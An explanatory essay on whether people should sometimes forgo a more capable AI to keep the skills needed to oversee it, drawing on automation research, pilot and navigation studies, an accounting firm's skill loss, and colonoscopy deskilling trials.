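# Holding back from a more capable AI to keep human understanding and oversight alive

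## What holding back means, and why anyone would do it

Holding back means choosing not to consult an AI that would probably give a better answer, to keep or build human skill or understanding. The choice comes up wherever people work with an AI that is better than they are at part of the job. It matters most for overseers, the people responsible for noticing and correcting an AI's errors or misconduct. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a senior radiologist who audits the findings of software that looks for bleeding in head scans.

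A software engineer who reviews code written by an AI oversees that AI. Suppose the service breaks and the cause is not obvious. The AI would probably find it in minutes, and the engineer might need the afternoon. The engineer still looks for it alone, because next month's reviews will depend on knowing how the system fits together. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One described occasionally keeping a problem from Claude while knowing that Claude could solve it: "It helps me keep myself sharp." Another explained that people who debug by hand read a lot of documentation and code unrelated to the fault, and learn how the whole system works by doing so. They said much less of this learning happens when Claude goes straight to the problem.

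An overseer who declines to ask a more capable AI is usually giving up a better answer today for a skill that may or may not matter later. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, experts with PhDs get about 65% right. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored at most 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 gets about 94%. In 2023 the best system could fix fewer than 5% of the real software faults in a test called SWE-bench, while leading systems now fix well over 90% of the faults in a human-validated version. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

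### The argument in four steps

The case for paying that price runs as follows.

1. **Overseeing an AI takes skill.** A person has to recognise that something is wrong before intervening. Experiments on whether people can check work they could not have done themselves test this claim. So does research on scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems.
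2. **Skill takes practice.** Pilots and navigators supply much of the evidence. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite work by Arthur and colleagues (1998), who found that unused skills decay, and that cognitive ones decay faster than physical ones. They also cite Casner and colleagues (2014), who found the same unevenness in airline pilots: those who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires.
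3. **Consulting the AI replaces practice.** Studies of people learning chess, school subjects and programming with help on demand bear on this. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect varied with the way they used it.
4. **So consulting the AI now can weaken oversight later.** The closest evidence comes from medicine. As Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, recounts, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI in four Polish centres. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of them before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison cannot rule out a change in the patients or the season.

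The conclusion uses "can" because every premise has exceptions. Checking work may take less skill than doing it, and Anthropic's staff prefer to delegate the tasks where it does. People can also practice outside the live job. Gan and Gan cite medical training, where simulation with deliberate practice has worked better than traditional clinical teaching for some skills. The claim that consulting an AI replaces practice looks the weakest, because the effect depends so much on how a person asks. An engineer who writes down a diagnosis before reading the AI's still gets most of the practice. One member of Anthropic's staff said they learned faster with Claude because it let them test more ideas.

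A different objection is that people may not need these skills later. Another engineer at Anthropic said that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will someday go back to the way it was, and doubted that it would. That is probably right about programming, but even if nobody writes code by hand again, somebody still has to tell bad code from good. A colleague worried "much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about their own skill set. Using AI well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires skills that using it may wear away. Anthropic's researchers call this the paradox of supervision.

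### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) already made most of the argument for holding back, using industrial process plants and some examples from the flight deck. A designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and, on rare occasions, taking over from it.

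Automation erodes the skills an operator needs to take over from it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Skills of timing and touch fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. By the time the operator is called to take over, something has already gone wrong, the right response is probably unusual, and there has been no time to get a feel for the state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

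Watching is no easier, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, as they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that the plant's owners installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It is a problem for advocates of holding back too, because practice can only restore the judgement people had before. If that judgement was not good enough to run the process, it may not be good enough to check the machine.

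Bainbridge also saw that the problem would get worse over time. The first automated plants were monitored by former manual operators who were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. One suggested remedy was a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impossible. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators took manual control on their own initiative during the night shift unless managers were present.

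The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to intervene. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of a version of this, in which an organisation chooses how much human practice to pay for alongside an automatic checker. With the best checker in their simulation, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% with the worst. But with the best checker it also stops paying for routine practice. When that checker first fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for staff used to the worst checker. These figures come from assumed parameters, not from measurements of a real workplace. The simulated managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, because a better checker lowers their expected costs overall.

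Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, systems that take many steps on their own. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge's operators could at least compare a reading with a target value, but an agent's user gets long text or code that often has no single correct version and arrives faster than anyone can review it. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence. As Gan and Gan observe, it does not specify how those people stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

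### What exactly gets lost

Unaided performance is how well a person does a task with the AI switched off, such as the share of tumours that a radiologist finds with the software disabled. The argument's predictions are about unaided performance, and results obtained with the AI running can hide a fall in it. The World Economic Forum article proposes testing overseers by whether they could still do the job without the AI. That standard is demanding, and it is the right one only if checking the work requires the ability to do it.

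Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. For example, a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may no longer notice when a clause is missing. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because help was there from the start. Nguyen (2026), in *Don’t let AI steal your first thought*, describes a trainee doctor who asks an AI for the likely diagnoses before writing any of the assessment. A trainee who does this every time may never learn to come up with the diagnoses unaided.

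Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling because scores fall from an earlier level. Never-skilling leaves no earlier score to compare with, and Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, report no direct evidence of it yet in clinical trainees. They also cite a harmless case, in which surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it and do not need to. But keyhole instruments don't produce advice that a surgeon has to evaluate, so a surgeon can lose the older technique and still be able to judge what the instrument does. That is not obviously true of a doctor using a diagnostic AI.

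Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when checking is possible. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, drawing on earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds: missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and following the machine when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong far more often than those of real products, so the figures indicate susceptibility but are a poor guide to error rates in hospitals. They do suggest that skill protects an overseer only partly, since the experienced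 readers could rate the images well but often followed the wrong suggestion. Holding back may preserve people's ability to check an AI's output without ensuring that they use it.

### Other reasons for not asking

People choose not to use AI for many reasons besides preserving their own skills. Some of Anthropic's engineers do not use Claude for tasks that take under ten minutes, or when explaining the background would take longer than doing the work. Some handle difficult design problems themselves because they doubt Claude's work would be good enough. Others keep a task because they enjoy it. A lawyer may avoid AI to keep a client's file off another company's servers.

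To separate these motives, suppose the AI were free, private and certain to be right about the question at hand. Cost, secrecy and distrust would no longer be reasons to avoid using it. The engineer who holds back would still have a reason, because the practice is preparation for a time when the AI may be wrong.

Holding back to keep human understanding alive is most easily mistaken for distrust of the AI, and workplace rules can combine the two motives. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, labels work "AI-restricted" either when the stakes demand human judgement, as in security audits, or when people need to work periodically without AI to stay competent. Distrust means keeping the AI away from the most consequential work every time, whereas practice is better done where a worse answer does little harm, and only often enough to maintain the skill. Practice also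 doesn't require giving up AI in general. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) explicitly rejects abstention and recommends only that people continue to use whatever abilities they want to keep.

### Skill for oversight, understanding for its own sake

The definition of holding back mentions skill or understanding, which are separate goals. For an overseer, skill matters as a means of catching errors, so the reason to hold back weakens if something else catches them as well. Gan and Gan accept that the human reserve an organisation needs may be small or even zero where a second independent check exists or the organisation can safely suspend the service.

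People may also want understanding for its own sake. A mathematician may want to know why a theorem is true, and a proof that nobody understands does not satisfy that wish. This reason for holding back remains however accurate AI becomes.

*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) similarly distinguishes a scientist's "meaningful human ownership" of a result, which includes understanding how the result came about and being able to defend it, from the expertise to do research independently. A student could have that ownership of a paper in which an AI did every calculation, and still be unable to do the next paper alone.

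The two goals also call for different behaviour. An overseer can practise on old cases with known answers, and an organisation can spread the practice across its staff so that somebody is always capable. Neither helps a person who wants to understand a particular result. But for that person, refusing to consult the AI is harder to justify, because its clear explanation may be the quickest way to understand.

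## How skills fade when machines take over: flying and navigation

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how practised skills fade, and some of the earliest tested themselves. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, describes one of them, Hill, who learned to type over five months of daily practice and then stopped. He tested himself 25 years later and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. Subjects in these early studies usually performed worse after the break, but they needed less practice to recover the skill than to learn it. Tatel thinks the saying about riding a bicycle describes this quick relearning. A returning cyclist wobbles for a minute before riding well, but someone who has to give CPR for the first time in years may not have time to relearn.

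### How fast skills fade

Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments and measure skill loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's performance varies. An average performer who loses one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the group as it stood at the end of training. Arthur and colleagues (1998) collected 189 results from 53 articles and, as Tatel reports, found almost no loss within a day but a loss of more than one standard deviation after a year without use. Skill declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, by an average of 1.15 standard deviations compared with 0.75.

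Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, analyzed far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports. They estimate that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for every month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. If that difference is real, people out of practice start making mistakes well before they slow down, which is a problem when their job is to catch errors. But it may come from differences between the tasks. In Tatel's earlier dissertation, which used nearly the same data, the monthly rates for speed and accuracy were not statistically different.

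Skill loss also varies widely around these averages. Wang's *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010), a meta-analysis of workplace training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of disuse. In Tatel's data, people kept real-world skills better than laboratory ones. They also lost accuracy more slowly if they had occasional chances to perform the task, which gives some hope that holding back from AI even a little could preserve much of a skill.

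Mental skills may fade faster because people repeat them less. Someone keeping a control stick aimed at a moving target makes many small corrections in a few minutes, and with enough of them the skill comes to need very little attention. Someone following a dozen-step procedure practises each step only once per run and has to remember which comes next. The gap in Arthur and colleagues' figures may be partly an artefact, though, because their mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which people have little reason to retain. Tatel and Ackerman's larger analysis cannot settle the matter because it covers only skills with a physical component. For the same reason, it is little help in estimating how fast people lose the ability to judge someone else's work, which is what an overseer mostly needs.

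### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Flying needs both kinds of skill, and researchers can test them separately. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

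Today's airline pilots fly often, but machines do much of the work. An autopilot moves the controls, and when a pilot flies by hand, a flight director shows which way to move them. A flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and switches to the next leg of the route automatically, while an alerting system reports faulty instruments. Pilots are supposed to follow along and check what the machines are doing, so they might keep their skills.

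*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the previous year. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) at an airport most had never flown to. A second pilot followed their instructions but gave no advice.

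The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off. On arrivals, they did not stray from their assigned course, height or speed significantly more often when flying by hand than on autopilot. They flew the approaches only by hand, and doing so without the flight director made no significant difference. With so few pilots, only a large difference would have been detectable. They had more trouble holding their speed in the missed approach, where a lot happens quickly.

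Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon. All of them had learned this early in their careers, and none still practised it. All but one could tune the beacon and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how the equipment worked, but they lost their place in the procedure. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Four did not set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing, three went below the minimum altitude and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. One pilot made none of these errors.

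For the last test, the experimenters secretly disabled the alerting system. They made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
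| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many had trouble responding. All five who did not look at the working altimeters in view elsewhere in the cockpit drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 14 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust. Half of them set off the warning at least four times.

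Pilots whose airline training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots in this training rehearse a few familiar failures, and that the practice does not carry over to new ones. An organisation that has its overseers practise on old cases to maintain their skills could run into the same problem.

The experimenters also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was on, and 5% when it was off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their skills if they follow the computer's work and lose them otherwise. That may be right, but easily distracted pilots could also make more errors without having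 lost any skill.

A bigger weakness is that nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so the error rates may include mistakes they would always have made. The best reason to think their skills decayed is that the pattern matches the 1971 experiment, which compared the same people before and after.

Other studies are less reassuring about pilots' manual flying skills. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) found that the level of practice and training significantly affected how well 57 Airbus pilots flew an approach and landing. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, concluded that automation erodes fine-motor skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which pilots believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew every manoeuvre below the standard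 for a US airline licence. If pilots misjudge their own skill this badly, an airline cannot rely on them to notice when they need practice.

### What regulators ask of airlines

In November 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued *Flightpath Management*, non-binding guidance that covers manual flying. The agency asks airlines to permit and encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the entire flight. The captain decides when, after considering the weather, the traffic, the crew's experience and the state of the aircraft.

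The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. It wants simulator training to include surprises as well as standard exercises, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that passing them may reveal little about their underlying skill.

Which system a pilot switches off matters more than the number of hours they practise. With the autopilot off but the flight director on, the pilot follows a marker by hand while the computer still works out where to go. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably too little even to keep instrument scanning sharp. It does nothing for the skill that had suffered most, keeping track of the flight without a map display, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work". The FAA counts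 such mental skills as part of manual flying, but its examples of what to switch off on routine flights are the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle. A pilot could practise with all three off and the map still on.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives airlines similar advice but judged that the concern did not justify a binding directive. Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether such guidance has made pilots fly better, so regulators cannot tell airlines how much practice is enough. The data for an evaluation probably exist, because the FAA asks airlines to check their own policies against training results and flight data.

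Airlines can also discourage practice without meaning to. In survey comments published in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, pilots describe employers who discourage or forbid hand flying, and say they fear showing up in the monitoring data that airlines collect on each flight. These comments don't show how common the problem is, but the fear is reasonable. Pilots usually fly a little less precisely by hand than the autopilot does, and the data will record the imprecision without showing that they were practicing.

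### The sextant and the tax form

Sailors can find their position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant, and the US Navy taught its officers to do so until satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the Navy ended all this training in the fleet in 2006. The Naval Academy dropped the subject in 1998 according to the newspaper, but in 2006 according to the Navy. Training resumed for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Academy in 2015. The Navy had become worried about cyberattacks, and one of the Academy's navigation instructors told the newspaper that the problem with relying on computers was that "there's no backup".

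A sextant makes a good backup because it doesn't rely on satellites, so an attack on satellite navigation would not disable it. But the Academy restored only three hours of familiarisation, within a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator points out that these hours leave out the core work of a celestial navigator. A graduate would know that the method exists but probably could not use it to find a ship's position. Most officers who trained between the subject's removal and its return had never learned the skill, so they could not expect to relearn it quickly, as Hill did with typing. The Coast Guard Academy dropped the subject for a shorter time, from 2005 to 2008, and the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the academy later required it again for first-year and final-year students.

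The Navy knew what it was giving up, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe that lost a skill without noticing. Its accountants had to work out how much value their clients' buildings, cars and machines lost each year. Because the accounts and the tax return follow different rules, someone also had to track the gap between the two sets of figures over time. In 2008 the firm brought in software that did all of this and produced a finished tax report. One experienced accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

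The software worked and kept up with changes in the law. It could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could get an explanation if they needed one. They began sending reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. Their managers saw faster work and no mistakes, so they did not insist on training and left one employee to keep up with the rules.

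In 2015 the firm dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, and that employee left soon after. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the gap between the two sets of figures, because the software had always done it and the accountants had not known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker. Its accountants then relearned the work from the old program's files, the tax rules and compulsory courses, and by the middle of 2017 they were clearly improving.

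Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly staff of the firm, but had no skill tests from any stage, so they cannot say how much anyone forgot. Two of the accountants had started around the time the software arrived and probably never learned the harder parts. The case still shows how workers and managers can both miss a loss of skill while they have a reliable tool. Managers took the tool away for reasons unrelated to how well it worked, and the same could happen to anyone who relies on a system that another company controls.

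### Which skills can people let go?

Many skills have disappeared without their loss doing any harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive handwriting and changing gears by hand, and note that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time away from learning a useful one. Whether a skill is safe to lose depends on how often the tool fails, whether the user can tell that it has failed, and how fast the user could relearn the skill. Comparing a calculator with satellite navigation illustrates these factors, though the comparison rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

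A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and if its battery dies, the blank screen makes the failure obvious. Someone who has forgotten long division could probably relearn it in an afternoon. Errors are more likely to come from the user pressing a wrong key. The wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the user will catch it only if they know roughly how large the answer should be. People can safely forget long division, but they should keep the ability to estimate.

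Satellite navigation fails more often, because the signals are weak and an enemy can jam them. A forged signal is worse than a lost one because it is harder to notice. The map can look normal while showing the ship in the wrong place. Relearning is also slower, and how much that matters depends on the time available. The accountants had months to recover and still found it painful, while a pilot close to a stall has seconds. A ship's crew that loses satellite navigation in mid-ocean might have days, which is enough for a rusty navigator with a sextant and a manual but probably not for someone who never learned.

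Obvious and hidden failures require different skills from different people. When a failure is obvious, somebody has to take over, and one or two good celestial navigators on each ship could be enough. But whoever is using the tool has to notice a hidden failure, so every officer on watch needs a rough sense of where the ship should be, given its speed, its heading and the time since the last fix. This takes much less training than using a sextant, and it is close to what Casner's pilots had lost. An organisation that lacks the resources to preserve a whole skill should probably start with the part that exposes hidden errors.

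Errors by AI systems that answer questions are hard to spot, since a wrong answer often reads as well as a right one. These systems will fail less often as they improve, and for some tasks they may become as dependable as a calculator. But as Bainbridge saw, people watch a machine less closely the less often it fails, so a larger share of the remaining errors can go unnoticed. How much this matters depends on the consequences of an error. A firm can correct a tax return a year late, but a pilot who descends below the minimum altitude may have no chance to correct the mistake.

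## How doctors perform once the AI is switched off

Hospitals record what a doctor finds at each examination, so researchers can compare the same doctors before and after the hospital introduces AI. Casner's pilots had no such record of their earlier performance. Most of this work concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining for polyps while pulling the camera back out. The most important to find are adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

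The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Hospitals take this rate seriously because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study described next, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones.

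### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial already under way at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed detection software, which then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system in place. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

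Before they had the software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true size of the fall is very uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

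Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at the centre with the highest starting rate but barely changed at the centre with the lowest. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could be regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good few months will probably do worse in the next few. Without the centre where detection fell most, the published counts show a drop from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer statistically significant.

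Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, lists further problems. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have removed. The study had only nineteen doctors, and most did too few examinations to be judged individually. The researchers also didn't have withdrawal times, which measure how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while removing the scope, and doctors who hurry this step find less regardless of skill.

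Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the study's other measures did not significantly decline, which they find hard to square with a real loss of skill. But the study was too small for this to be strong evidence against such a loss. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the number varies so much between patients that the study could not confirm the fall. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, held steady at about 0.06 per examination, but the margin of error is roughly half that figure, so a sizeable fall could have gone undetected. Still, there is no evidence in the data that the doctors were missing more of these advanced adenomas.

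### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

Three explanations could account for the Polish result, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Detection with the AI on | Detection after the AI is removed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors lost skill | Partly protected by the software | Stays low until they relearn | More unaided practice |
| Doctors search less hard when the AI is off | Normal or better | Recovers when they search properly again | Feedback and minimum inspection times |
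| Later patients had fewer adenomas | Also lower | Depends on the patients | A better comparison |

There is good reason to suspect that differences between the patients affected the result. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the four centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. The later unaided patients were younger (median age 59, compared with 62), and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues argue that this change should have raised detection, since men have more adenomas. But younger people have fewer, and the adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from those 60 and over. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. The patients from the waiting lists may also have had less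 wrong with them, since their examinations could wait.

In the same three months, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is lower than their unaided rate of 28.4% before it was introduced. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a pooled analysis of 48 randomised trials, found that this product increases detection by about a quarter, which should have raised the doctors' rate to about 36%. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off, and a change in the patients would have that effect.

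A heavier workload could also explain the drop in detection rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

That doubt is well founded, because these doctors never stopped practising. They did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more unaided work than most schemes for holding back would require. Tatel and Ackerman estimate that even people who stop practising altogether take months to lose half their accuracy. If the AI did cause the fall in Poland, working without it every other day or so was not enough to prevent the fall. That would be a problem for the argument for holding back, which assumes that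 people lack practice.

Lower effort fits the timing better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI advice become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the colonoscopy screen when the software was on, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. But the doctors in both experiments had help or expected it, while the Polish doctors could see that the software was off. Lower effort could explain the Polish result only if a lazier way of searching carried over from one day to the next, and withdrawal times would have been the obvious place to look for that.

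Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation", in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who can count on the software to spot polyps may spend less attention on scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. The idea is plausible, but if the Polish doctors had used the spare attention well, their results with the AI on should have been better than 25.3%.

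In their reply to the journal's letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. On this evidence, a changed mix of patients probably explains a good part of the fall. The study cannot rule out that AI made the doctors search less carefully. Lost skill is the least likely of the three explanations.

### Taking the AI away again

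A Norwegian trial came closer to a direct test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which a doctor can judge on the spot, rather than those in which they found adenomas.

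The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly. Of the 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start and five did better.

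Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. A lapse in effort could explain such a recovery, but a hundred unaided examinations might also be enough to restore a skill that had declined slightly.

The trial is only partly reassuring. The software did not help the experienced doctors even while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about five percentage points in their unaided rate, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two years they spent in the trial, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

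A longer study from Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline. It followed one hospital's doctors for three years, with AI software installed in half the examination rooms, and matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in the rooms without AI, and those who had started lower stayed about the same. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

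*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, interprets them quite differently. It notes that doctors found larger growths significantly more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. It attributes this to the software distracting doctors with trivial polyps. But a cancer is usually much harder to overlook than a tiny adenoma, so a gap this wide may mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. If so, other comparisons between the rooms are unreliable too.

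The worry for trainees is never-skilling, in which they rely on AI from the start and never learn to work without it. The little evidence so far is favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked at the later independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures. Six people are too few to settle much. There are more randomised trials of trainees, but all those pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* measured detection with the software running, and none tested the trainees afterwards without it. A European training curriculum by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, requires basic competence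 in standard procedures before a doctor uses AI. It makes no recommendation on whether trainees should begin with AI or add it later, because there is so little evidence.

Radiology has large trials of AI assistance but much less research on how radiologists perform once it is removed. Sánchez appraised nine main studies across medicine, and only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided work after a period of using AI. The mammogram experiment described earlier measured automation bias, so it cannot show whether years of reading with AI make radiologists worse at reading alone.

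### What the patient gives up

A doctor who switches off the software to stay sharp may send a patient home with an adenoma that the software would have flagged, which is more serious than the afternoon an engineer loses by debugging alone. The size of this risk depends on how much the software improves detection, and trial results differ on that.

Zhou summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. In the pooled results, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. In some trials, doctors examined each patient twice in a row to see what the first examination had missed. Doctors in these trials missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it, according to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*.

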